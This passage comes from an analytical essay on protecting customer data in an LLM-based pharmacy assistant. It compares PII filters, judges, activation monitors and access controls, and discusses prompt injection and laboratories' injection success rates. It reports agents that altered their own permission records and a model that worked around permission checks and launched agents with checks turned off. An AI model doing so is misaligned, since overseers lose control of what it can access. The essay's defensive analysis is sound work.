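- GLiNER2, a small general-purpose model that looks for whatever kinds of item the user names (Zaratiana and colleagues built their detector on it)
- o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge
- Claude Opus, a larger Anthropic model, as a judge

DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning, was the hardest model to check. Its outputs contained 89 leaked email addresses, 100 names and 50 US social security numbers, and the gatekeepers caught:

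| Gatekeeper | Email addresses | Names | Social security numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | 89 of 89 | 0 of 100 | 13 of 50 |
| Word classifier | 33 of 89 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 50 |
| GLiNER2 | 89 of 89 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| o4-mini as judge | 61 of 89 | 34 of 100 | 23 of 50 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 37 of 89 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 |

The patterns caught every email address with no false alarms, but they caught no names. They had no rule for names, and one would be hard to write because nothing about the shape of "Morgan" separates it from other capitalised words. The 13 social security numbers show that a pattern can miss even a number with an official format if whoever wrote the pattern didn't anticipate every way of writing the number.

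GLiNER2's apparent win is misleading because it flagged every output in the tests for social security numbers and email addresses, which guarantees perfect recall. For social security numbers, it caught all 50 leaks and had an F1 of 0.667. F1 equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of leaks caught, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the leaks missed. So 0.667 = 100/(100 + *FP*), which gives 50 false alarms, one for each output that contained no social security number. The same calculation for email addresses gives 11 false alarms, which again means it flagged all 100 outputs. Every output leaked a name, so the test for names can't distinguish a good detector from one that flags everything. The paper also gives two different averages for GLiNER2's recall on this model, 0.981 and 0.489.

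Claude Opus had nearly the opposite strengths to the patterns. On DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it caught every name but missed every social security number, although its instructions listed those numbers as high risk and told it to flag them. On Llama 3.3's outputs, it caught all 100 social security numbers. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning places private details in altered contexts that are harder to recognise. That may be right, but the numbers themselves were unaltered, since the researchers counted a leak only if the original string reappeared.

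Both judges are well behind the models available in late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a current judge would catch. The variation in results from one model's answers to another's is more likely to persist, so a company that tested its judge on one model's answers and then switched models would need to test it again.

Combining gatekeepers helps when one catches what another misses. If the pharmacy had blocked any output that either the patterns or Claude Opus flagged, it would have caught all the email addresses and names in this test. It would still have caught only 13 of the 50 social security numbers, because Claude Opus flagged none that the patterns missed.

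### Languages and names

A filter that performs well on average can still protect some people much less well than others. On PII-Masking-300k, Privacy Filter's recall ranged from 0.937 in Dutch to 0.969 in French across all six languages. De Bourcy and colleagues also wrote tests in 13 languages that were rare or absent in the filter's training data. On those tests, recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

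The gap was wider in the test with a cue before the item. Recall was 0.715 in Turkish, 0.719 in Arabic and 0.821 in Korean, the highest for any language other than English. The model card lists English recall as 0.956 in this comparison but 0.863 in the table by type of item, apparently for the same 1,181 examples. The share of private items the filter missed in Turkish was about six times the English share if the first figure is right, or about twice if the second is.

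Uppala reports a far worse drop, with an F1 of 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian against 0.397 for English, and advises against using the filter for non-Latin scripts. Those figures come from encyclopedia-style and news-style texts meant for testing name recognition. Many of the people they name are presumably public figures, whose names the filter is supposed to leave alone. The filter scored only 0.07 for Portuguese on the same texts, although OpenAI measured a recall of 0.931 on Portuguese private data. The near-zero scores therefore probably exaggerate the drop, though OpenAI's own tests show that some of it is real. On customer-support messages, where the data is private, Uppala found that the filter did slightly better in French, German and Spanish than in English, and somewhat worse in Danish.

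The filter's accuracy depends on the kind of name as well as the language. De Bourcy and colleagues write that it is more likely to miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, initials, and references that rely heavily on honorifics. It is also more likely to miss names that were rare in its training data or that follow a different pattern from most of it. It could therefore miss the name of a London customer who writes to the pharmacy in perfect English.

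An overall score can hide differences between groups. Suppose a filter catches 99% of names for 95% of the pharmacy's customers, but only 70% for the other 5%. Its overall recall is 97.6%, yet it is 30 times as likely to miss a name in the smaller group. It would also tend to miss the same people's names each time, and a second filter trained on similar data might miss them too.

The pharmacy has one advantage over a general-purpose filter because it already knows its customers' names. In *Redacting Personal Data*, the patterns that missed every reference still caught the name of every document's main subject, because the software had that name in advance and searched for it. The pharmacy's check for another customer's details could likewise search the answer for names and addresses from the retrieved records. This would work equally well for common and rare names, but it would miss nicknames,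 misspellings and anyone whose name is not in a record, such as a neighbour who took in the parcel.

### Fitting a filter to one product

A company can also train a filter further on its own examples. When OpenAI did this with SPY, using 1% of the training data raised the token F1 from 0.545 to 0.879, and using 10% raised it to 0.962. Much of what the filter learned was probably SPY's conventions, such as marking only the details of the person asking. Learning conventions is still useful, since the pharmacy has its own, but the score of 0.962 may not carry over to texts unlike those in SPY.

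Uppala found that XLM-RoBERTa, an older language model, outperformed Privacy Filter without extra training after learning from about 500 labelled examples of synthetic English text, or only 100 in French, German or Spanish. On medical text, XLM-RoBERTa needed about 1,000 examples to do slightly better, and thousands more barely helped, leaving it with an F1 of 0.477. This is hard to compare with OpenAI's 0.962 because Uppala used a different model and scoring method, but it suggests that extra training won't always give such a large improvement on medical text.

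Someone has to label those examples, and relabel them if the policy changes. Walia and colleagues improved bc2, which runs on a language model, mostly by rewriting its instructions after they saw what the first version missed, including abbreviations they hadn't thought of.

De Bourcy and colleagues describe their filter as an aid, "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee", and recommend that companies test it on text like their own before using it. They advise particular caution in medical settings, where a missed item can expose a patient and an unnecessary redaction can remove something the reader needs. They say these settings should keep a way to refer cases to a person.

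## Private information that depends on context, inference or paraphrase

Even a filter that detects every phone number and address needs information about the reader to determine which answers to block. Answers can also reveal private information by describing, implying or paraphrasing it, without containing a recognisable item such as a phone number. The premise that a filter can recognise private information has to cover these cases too.

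### What makes a disclosure proper

Contextual integrity, the theory behind Das and Fioretto's rule for doctors and insurers, judges a disclosure by the norms of its setting. The information scientist who developed it, Helen Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, divides each norm into five parts:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
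- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes (with the subject's consent, for example, or in confidence, or because the law requires it)

Nissenbaum argues that a description of a disclosure is ambiguous until it specifies the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. Survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin supported this, since people could interpret an incomplete description in different ways. She also rejects deciding whether information is private only by whether it is "sensitive", and a PII detector decides in much the same way.

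The pharmacy might pass on Ben Morgan's phone number in any of these ways:

| Recipient | Terms | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Morgan, logged in | He asks which number the courier will ring | Yes |
| The courier | To arrange today's delivery | Yes |
| The courier | To advertise its other services | No |
| Ben's sister | He has told the pharmacy that she handles his orders | Yes |
| A stranger | None | No |

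The sender, the subject and the type of information are the same in every row, so a filter that reads only the number gets the same input each time. Suppose the assistant gives out phone numbers in 1,000 answers, 10 of them to the wrong person, and nothing else in the text helps identify those 10. Blocking all 1,000 gives 100% recall and 1% precision. Blocking a random half lowers recall to about 50% and leaves precision at about 1%. A better detector wouldn't change this, because the text doesn't show whether the number is going to the right person.

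The check therefore needs three further inputs:

- Who is asking. This should come from the login, since anyone can type that they are Ben Morgan.
- Whom the information is about. The retrieval step can pass on the customer number attached to each record.
- Why the information is passing. This means the purpose of the request and any permission on file.

Nissenbaum accepts that designers can sometimes fix some of the five parts in advance if the setting is narrow enough. In the pharmacy example, the pharmacy is always the sender and the recipient is usually the subject, so comparing contact details with the logged-in account would be enough to check most answers without a language model. But that check would wrongly block Ben's sister unless the pharmacy had recorded his permission in a form its software could read.

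### A medicine described but not named

Suppose a customer lets his daughter track his deliveries but not see what he orders. She asks the assistant whether the parcel can stay in a hot car. It advises against this and adds that the tablets may take a few weeks to lift his mood. The answer doesn't name a person, diagnosis or drug, so a PII detector and a drug-name filter would both let it through. The daughter can still work out that her father is probably taking an antidepressant.

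Nissenbaum compares this kind of reasoning to a food chain, in which people derive more revealing information from less revealing information. She retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest mentions at a party that the first person who confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Later a guest greets the priest and says he was the first person to confess to him. The guest's remark is harmless by itself, so a check of that remark alone would let it through.

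The pharmacy could tell a judge to treat any description of a medicine's purpose or effects as health information. That would probably block the answer to the daughter, but it would block the same advice to her father, who needs it, unless the judge was also given the recipient's identity.

### Harmless details that add up

A conversation can also identify someone without giving their name. Suppose the pharmacy has 40,000 customers, and over several turns the assistant reveals four things about one of them: she is a woman (half of all customers), she lives in a particular village (1 in 100), she was born in 1961 (1 in 60) and she has her parcels delivered in the evening (1 in 10). If these details are independent, the expected number of other customers who match all four is

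40,000 × 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/60 × 1/10 ≈ 0.33

The details therefore point to her alone about 70% of the time. Real populations are similar. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Latanya Sweeney showing that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, are enough to single out half the US population.

A filter that checks each answer separately would pass all four. A company that holds the customer list could sensibly use a filter that keeps the whole conversation and counts how many customers still match. That filter still wouldn't have the facts that the recipient already knew. A neighbour, for example, might need only the year of birth to identify the customer. There is also little evidence on how well agents handle information that builds up over time. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), existing privacy benchmarks test agents on one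 task at a time, and none follows a single agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment.

### Traits that nobody disclosed

Sometimes a model can infer a private fact that isn't in any record. Staab and colleagues tested this on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. They labelled the profiles by hand for eight traits, including age, income and location, and asked nine models to guess the traits from the comments. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. In one of the paper's examples, it placed a writer in Melbourne because the writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre used mainly there.

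The researchers then used a commercial Microsoft tool to remove the places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected in the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the traits the tool was supposed to hide, removal helped most in the easiest cases, where writers tended to state the trait outright. Accuracy in those cases fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. In the small group of hardest cases, accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%.

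One answer from the pharmacy would usually reveal less than these profiles, which had about 11 comments each and came from forums the researchers chose because they seemed likely to contain personal details. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models can probably infer more, since larger models did better in this test (Llama 2 scored 51% at its smallest size and 66% at its largest).

Later work also found that casual questions to chatbots revealed people's travel, opinions and personal circumstances. University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a dataset of nearly 250,000 real user queries with more than 150,000 phrases marked as private. The researchers used the data to train small models that could warn users before they send a prompt, and report that these can outperform much larger general models. That suggests software can learn to spot some of these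 cues, but the study is preliminary and covers what users type, not what assistants answer.

The pharmacy's assistant might infer that a customer is pregnant from an order for folic acid and a question about nausea. If it congratulates her, a judge could flag the answer, but a comparison with her records would not, because they don't mention a pregnancy. If the inference only changes which vitamins the assistant recommends, the text may contain nothing to flag, but her partner could still infer the pregnancy by reading the chat on a shared account.

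### Memorised text and near copies

Private information can also come from the model's training data. A model can retain passages or facts from that data and later reproduce them, which is called memorisation. The assistant could therefore give out an address from an old web page, even though the pharmacy never held it.

An obvious defence is to block any output that matches the training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that does this as the model writes. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token. The check uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports a match that isn't there. Storing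 every sequence from about 800 gigabytes of training text would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The Bloom filter took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out sequences that weren't repeated, so an address that appeared on a single web page could be missing from it.

The filter blocked every exact copy of a stored sequence, but near copies still got through. If the model has to change one token in ten, it can alter a spelling or a punctuation mark and then continue with the memorised passage. The altered text can still reveal private information, since "12 Third Street" identifies the same house as "12 3rd St."

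To see how much exact matching misses, Ippolito and colleagues also counted passages from unfiltered models that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. This found up to twice as many memorised passages as exact matching. They caution that the threshold can overcount or undercount them. They worked with public text and code, not private records, so the doubling isn't an estimate for personal data.

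The pharmacy couldn't run this filter on a rented model anyway unless the developer released the training data or ran the filter itself. Ippolito and colleagues had the same problem with GPT-3.

More recent work has found limits to training models with exact string matching. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching small models to protect private details. One rewarded a model for leaving out listed strings and including others. The other used a judge that could read people's comments on earlier answers to the same request. For one model, the share of answers that leaked nothing and included the needed information was 19.1% before training, 21.9% after training with string matching and 32.6% after training with the judge. The two methods used different training data, which may explain part of the gap. String matching reduced leaks largely by making the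 model withhold information that the task required.

### What agents disclose in context

In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. Each task came with a list of facts that certain people should not receive. The researchers had a language model judge each fact from three points of view, ranging from very protective of privacy to fairly relaxed, and kept only those it judged wrong to disclose from all three. They also checked the lists against privacy laws. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 94.3% of the labels marking facts as protected.

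In one task, an agent writes to an engineering manager about job candidates. Its source documents contain a note on one candidate's misdemeanour record, which the manager does not need to see. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included the note in the email.

All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, but they differed widely in how often they leaked at least one protected fact. Half of the results are:

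| Agent software and model | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-6 Astra | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing, kept only tasks where another agent had already leaked information, and did not give the agents the lists or the privacy policies, so these leak rates do not represent ordinary office work. The comparison between types of information is more useful for judging a filter. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

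PII detectors also work best on card numbers and usually have no category for preferences. If the pharmacy's model and its filter both handle account numbers well and contextual details badly, the filter will catch few of the model's leaks. Its recall on those leaks could be far below its score on a general benchmark.

Better instructions to the agent can prevent some of these leaks before any filter runs. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested several sets of privacy instructions on three agents across 117 scenarios. The best set, called "recipient-typed", cut the leak rate from 51.7% to 16.2% among tasks the agents didn't refuse. The agents also became more useful, which is encouraging because *CI-Work* (2026), another test of office agents, found that agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more.

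### Using a language model as the judge

A defender of the final layer could reply that a language model can weigh context in a way that a pattern or a small classifier can't. *Privacy in Action* (2025) describes a method called PrivacyChecker, in which a model lists each flow of information with its sender, recipient and type, then decides whether each flow is appropriate. *PiSAs* (2026) uses this method as a final-layer guardrail built directly on Nissenbaum's theory. It checks every message an agent writes before the message goes out, and removes or generalises whatever the model disallows.

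Judges usually agree with humans when they are told what information to protect. Guo and colleagues gave their judge a list of protected facts and barred recipients for each task, and it agreed with a human on 92% of 50 tasks. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge looked for a known secret and matched the human verdict in 93 of 100 conversations. That test counted a leak only if the conversation revealed the secret completely and explicitly, so it is weak evidence that judges can catch hints such as the one about the father's tablets.

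It's harder for a judge to decide for itself what is private. Tamber and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers labelled 60 answers themselves and compared four judges with those labels. The judges' average κ on leaks was:

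| What the judge had besides the task and the answer | Average κ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| People's comments on another answer to the same request | 0.54 |
| People's comments on both answers, including the one under review | 0.59 |

For comparison, Guo and colleagues' judge had a κ of 0.83. The tests used different scenarios, so the rules may not account for the whole gap, but the improvement within the table also suggests that judges need more than the text. The best judge, GPT-5.5, reached 0.59 without any comments, and newer models may do better.

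Some of the disagreement will remain however good the judge is, because people disagree too. In the same study, pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether an answer leaked information, compared with about 51% expected by chance (κ = 0.56). *CIDER* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's own choices about disclosure. Most models did better on scenarios where people agreed and struggled with personal or ambiguous ones. The pharmacy would have to choose a rule for such cases and write it down.

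The wording of that rule could matter a lot. The *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) compared models given no privacy instructions with models explicitly permitted to include specific details "where relevant". On tasks where the details weren't relevant, this permission raised the disclosure rate from 38.0% to 75.0%. The benchmark tested models that were writing answers, but a model judging answers might apply a permissive sentence in its policy just as loosely.

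To check the answer to the daughter, the pharmacy's judge would need at least:

- the identity of the logged-in user, from the login system
- the person each retrieved record is about
- the permissions on file (she may see delivery dates but not medicines)
- the purpose of her request
- the earlier turns of the conversation
- a written rule for medicines that the answer describes without naming

A judge hosted by another company would therefore expose more than the answer. Access control also needs much of the information on the list. If the software can determine that the daughter isn't allowed to see her father's medicines, it can leave them out of the prompt. That leaves the judge with cases that access rules handle badly, such as a trait inferred from permitted data or a detail that the recipient may see for one purpose but not another.

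### Reading the model's activations

Das and Fioretto doubt that any check on text alone can reliably detect violations that depend on context. Their system, NeuroFilter, uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They train a set of weights *w* on examples of proper and improper requests to separate the two. The score for a new prompt with activations *a* is the inner product ⟨*a*, *w*⟩, the sum of each activation times its weight. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses before the model writes an answer.

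For longer conversations, NeuroFilter measures how far the activations move at each turn, *v*ₜ = *a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁, and keeps a running total with a separate set of weights, *u*:

*C*ₜ = Σ⟨*v*ₖ, *u*⟩ = ⟨*a*ₜ − *a*₀, *u*⟩

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on how far the conversation has moved from its starting point in the direction that training associated with improper requests. Small steps can therefore add up to cross the threshold even if no single message looks suspicious.

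In simulated insurance conversations of 20 turns each, NeuroFilter caught every attempt to obtain information improperly. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety classifier, missed 65% of them and flagged all the harmless conversations. NeuroFilter added about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with about 379 for Llama Guard. But the test was small, and even 40 conversations without a miss would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 7%. The paper's results table gives NeuroFilter a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which is hard to reconcile with a few dozen test conversations, where a single false alarm would be more than 1%.

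The pharmacy could use this method only if it ran the model itself or its provider offered the check, since companies that rent a model usually receive its text but not its activations. It would also need training examples from its own setting, because Das and Fioretto found that the direction associated with a violation differs between contexts. NeuroFilter detects improper intent in what the user writes, so it would not catch a case where a customer asks an ordinary question and the retrieval step fetches someone else's record.

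## Deliberate attempts to obtain data, and controls that do not depend on spotting them

The resistance premise is that the final layer still works when someone is trying to extract data. High recall on accidental leaks is weak support for this. If a filter misses one address in ten, an accidental leak gets past it only by chance, but an attacker can search for the ones it misses. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 118 studies of defences for systems that use retrieval. Testers who adapted to a defence had recovered protected data in 5 of the 14 studies that measured leaks in the answer, but in only 1 of the 26 that measured whether the system withheld restricted documents. The comparison is rough because some defences may have faced harder tests than others, and only 11 of the 118 studies let an attacker adjust over several queries.

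The pharmacy's attacker could be a customer who asks for other people's records in the chat, or an outsider who never logs in but writes something the assistant will later retrieve, such as a note in the courier's system. Both may use prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The outsider mainly endangers the customer whose session retrieves the note, because the assistant is working with that customer's permissions.

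### Why prompt injection may never go away

In December 2025 a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that designers should plan for some of these attacks to succeed. He starts from SQL injection, an older flaw in websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a careless website pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the database may run part of that text as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text separate. David C argues that language models allow no such repair:

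1. A model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The pharmacy's instructions, the order record and the courier's note all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token.
2. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark which text is data, or try to detect attacks. All of these lay a distinction over a technology that lacks one, so they make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out.
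3. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable, and companies have to treat it as a residual risk.
4. Designers should therefore use ordinary software to limit what a misled model can do. If the remaining risk is still too great, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority has induced to use its own authority on their behalf. If the pharmacy's assistant can read every order, but each customer may see only their own, a customer might persuade it to fetch a neighbour's order. The database would receive what looks like a valid request, because the assistant is allowed to read that order. Programmers can guard against this in ordinary software, but he thinks the risk in a language model can only be reduced, so designers should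 assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

He also warns against lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request to get past them. Companies should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. They should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early failures may give a warning.

The weakest step is from the first two points to the third. A model without a built-in boundary might still learn to respect one almost all the time, and David C hedges accordingly, writing that there is "a good chance" the problem will never have a proper fix. His advice applies whenever attacks succeed too often given the harm they could do, even if the problem could eventually be fixed, and measurement can partly settle whether they do.

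### The laboratories' own figures

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. These rates vary greatly by setting, even for one model. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

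Later results are much better. In May, 31.5% of attempted attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 working in a web browser succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of prompt injection through retrieved content.

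Safeguards that try to spot or resist attacks can do a lot, and a reader of the NCSC's post could easily underestimate them. But the near-zero results don't transfer directly to the pharmacy, because they come from Anthropic's own software. The pharmacy would connect a rented model to its own tools and might not get the same safeguards. The tests also concern instructions hidden in outside content, not customers who lie about themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A customer might make such a claim by falsely saying that he collects his neighbour's prescriptions.

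OpenAI has published less. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 had only one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks through connectors to outside services. In December 2025, after its testers discovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI gave the agent in its Atlas browser a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. It still warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the company advises users to give agents specific instructions and not broad access. Like the NCSC's advice, this limits the damage from an undetected attack.

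### Limiting whose records the assistant can reach

Access control can protect the pharmacy's other customers without recognising an attack at all, provided that the model doesn't choose whose data to fetch. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this problem in a system that serves many hotels. Each hotel is a tenant, meaning a customer whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system. They express what a misled model can reach as

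Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for all *t* in *E*(*p*)

Here *p* is the account making the request, *E*(*p*) is the set of tenants whose data it may read, and Rows(*t*) is the data of tenant *t*. If the pharmacy's assistant uses one account that can read all 40,000 customers' orders, one successful attack could expose them all. If it uses the logged-in customer's permissions, *E*(*p*) contains only that customer, whatever query the model generates.

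A tool that takes a customer number and an order number lets the model name any customer. Baig and colleagues would make a small change, removing the customer number from the tool call and having the server take it from the login credential, which carries a cryptographic signature that the model can't forge. An attacker who fully controls the model then has no way to request another customer's order. A customer who tracks her father's deliveries would first get a list of the accounts she may use, and the server would check her choice against it.

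The comparison of the two designs covered 373 trials with eight model configurations. When the model named the tenant, the server correctly checked that the account was entitled to that tenant's data, but the check didn't help because the account was entitled to more data than the task required. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible pretext, it requested out-of-scope data 26 times, and the server supplied it every time. Without the tenant field, the model could not make that request through a tool call. In 12 of 56 trials, however, the agent altered the stored record of what it was allowed to read, which that set-up had left writable.

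The permission record therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Anthropic found another reason for this when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases the model worked around broken permission checks, and in very rare cases it started other agents with the checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. No outside attacker was involved, and the model was always trying to finish the user's task.

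A company could instead tell the model the access rules and trust it to follow them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested this in a small study of 298 cases, where models wrote database queries for users who were allowed to see only certain rows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 2.82% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 50.34%. Both are old models, and newer ones would probably do better. But ordinary software can easily compare two customer numbers, and it will apply the rule the same way however persuasive the customer is.

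Checking the customer's permissions is not enough when the assistant writes to someone else. An email to the courier should contain only what the courier is allowed to see, even if the customer is allowed to see much more. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) discusses a similar assistant that drafts replies to email from many senders, and calls for software to enforce access rules deterministically when there are several users.

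### Where to put the permission check

Some products search all their documents and then remove the forbidden ones from the results. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries before the permission check ran. A mistake in that check would pass the text to the model. Filtering inside the database avoids this by keeping forbidden documents out of the results.

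*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared filtering in the application with filtering in the database, using 50,000 documents that belonged to 20 tenants. It simulated ordinary programming errors in the application's filter, not attacks. Over 1,000 queries, leakage between tenants fell from 0.2% to zero when the database did the filtering, but that is a difference of two queries and could easily be chance. The better argument for the design is that a rule in the database applies to every query, including one whose author forgot about permissions. The paper's sample query doesn't quite achieve this, because the tenant is one of the query's own conditions and a programmer could leave it out. The pharmacy would therefore also want a row-level rule stored in the database.

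In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) set up three invented tenants with 100 documents each and sent 300 queries asking for another tenant's material. Liu and colleagues report that moving the permission check into the database eliminated leakage between tenants in this study too.

Central enforcement also leaves fewer places to make a mistake. Baig and colleagues point out that *n* tools using *m* tables create up to *n* × *m* places where a programmer could omit the filter, or up to 200 with 10 tools and 20 tables. They describe two remedies. If the database enforces the rule, a query that would bypass it fails with an error. Companies that can't alter their database can enforce the rule in one shared application module instead, but a query that bypasses the module can return every tenant's data. The system they measured used this weaker version.

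The effect on speed depends on the database design and how the filter is written. Queries restricted by tenant and category took 0.46 milliseconds in Budigi and Sirigiri's database design and 1.77 milliseconds in the split design. Baig and colleagues let an account cover several tenants and found that one way of writing the filter made queries 57 times slower because the database could no longer use its index. A different query restored the speed where the tenant column had an index.

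All these controls rely on correct permission labels. Liu and colleagues tested a system that treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. When they removed 12.5% of the labels, word-for-word copying of protected text returned at rates of 9.4% to 12.5%. The pharmacy should therefore withhold any record without a label. Some customers would get no answer until staff fixed the record, but that is much less harmful than showing a prescription to a stranger.

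### Access control and an output check under the same attacks

Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, compared several controls on one system. They gave a small model a store of 100,000 lines of invented names and US social security numbers, then ran the same automated attacks against four versions. One had no added control and one had access control. Another used Presidio to redact retrieved documents before the model received them, and the last used NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails to check the finished answer. The number of successful attacks was:

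| Control | Obtaining personal data (50 attempts) | Injection in the prompt (500) | Injection in retrieved text (160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 500 | 160 |
| Access control | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Presidio before the model | 0 | 500 | 160 |
| NeMo Guardrails on the answer | 50 | 500 | 160 |

Moulton and colleagues estimated each attack's chance of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts, to avoid treating zero successes as zero risk. For personal data, access control lowered the estimate from 51/52 (98%) to 1/52 (about 2%). In their simulation of financial losses, the expected loss fell from about $314,000 to $19,000 with access control, to $134,000 with Presidio and to $312,000 with the output check. The dollar amounts depend on assumed breach costs, so the ranking of the controls is more useful.

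The experiment can't quite establish that access control is decisively better than the final layer. The researchers modelled access control by making the personal data unreachable, so its result of zero was close to guaranteed, whereas real permission rules could contain errors. Its perfect score against injection in the prompt is also odd, because hiding records does not by itself stop a model from following an instruction. The paper elsewhere describes the control as rejecting unauthorised requests before they reach the model, which might explain that score.

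The output check was also unlikely to catch the leaks. In *Quantifying Return on Controls in LLM Cybersecurity*, a thesis on the same work, Moulton (2025) notes that NeMo Guardrails offered no robust filtering of finished answers "out of the box". The 50 leaks therefore show what happens when a company installs a guardrail without configuring it for personal data. Presidio removed every number when it ran at an earlier stage. A final layer could also use it, and it might have caught many of the numbers in the answers, though nobody tested that.

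### Limiting what untrusted text can do

Strict separation of customers doesn't stop the outsider's note in the courier's system. The assistant retrieves it during Ben Morgan's session, when it has permission to read Ben's orders and perhaps to send email. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. If *P*(*u*) is what the user may do and *P*(*s*) is what the author of a source may do, a model that has read sources 1 to *k* keeps only

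*P*(*u*) ∩ *P*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*s*ₖ)

After reading the courier's note, the assistant could do only what both Ben and the note's author are allowed to do. It couldn't open more of Ben's records or email them anywhere. But Ben also couldn't ask it to read the note and then change his delivery address, unless he approved the change outside the model. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

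Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, try to recover some of that usefulness. They accept that filters make attacks harder, since an attacker has to deceive both the model and the filter, but they regard filters as unable to guarantee anything. Their principle is that after an agent has taken in untrusted text, the text must have no way to trigger an action that does harm. They describe six patterns, which the pharmacy could use like this:

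| Pattern | At the pharmacy | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
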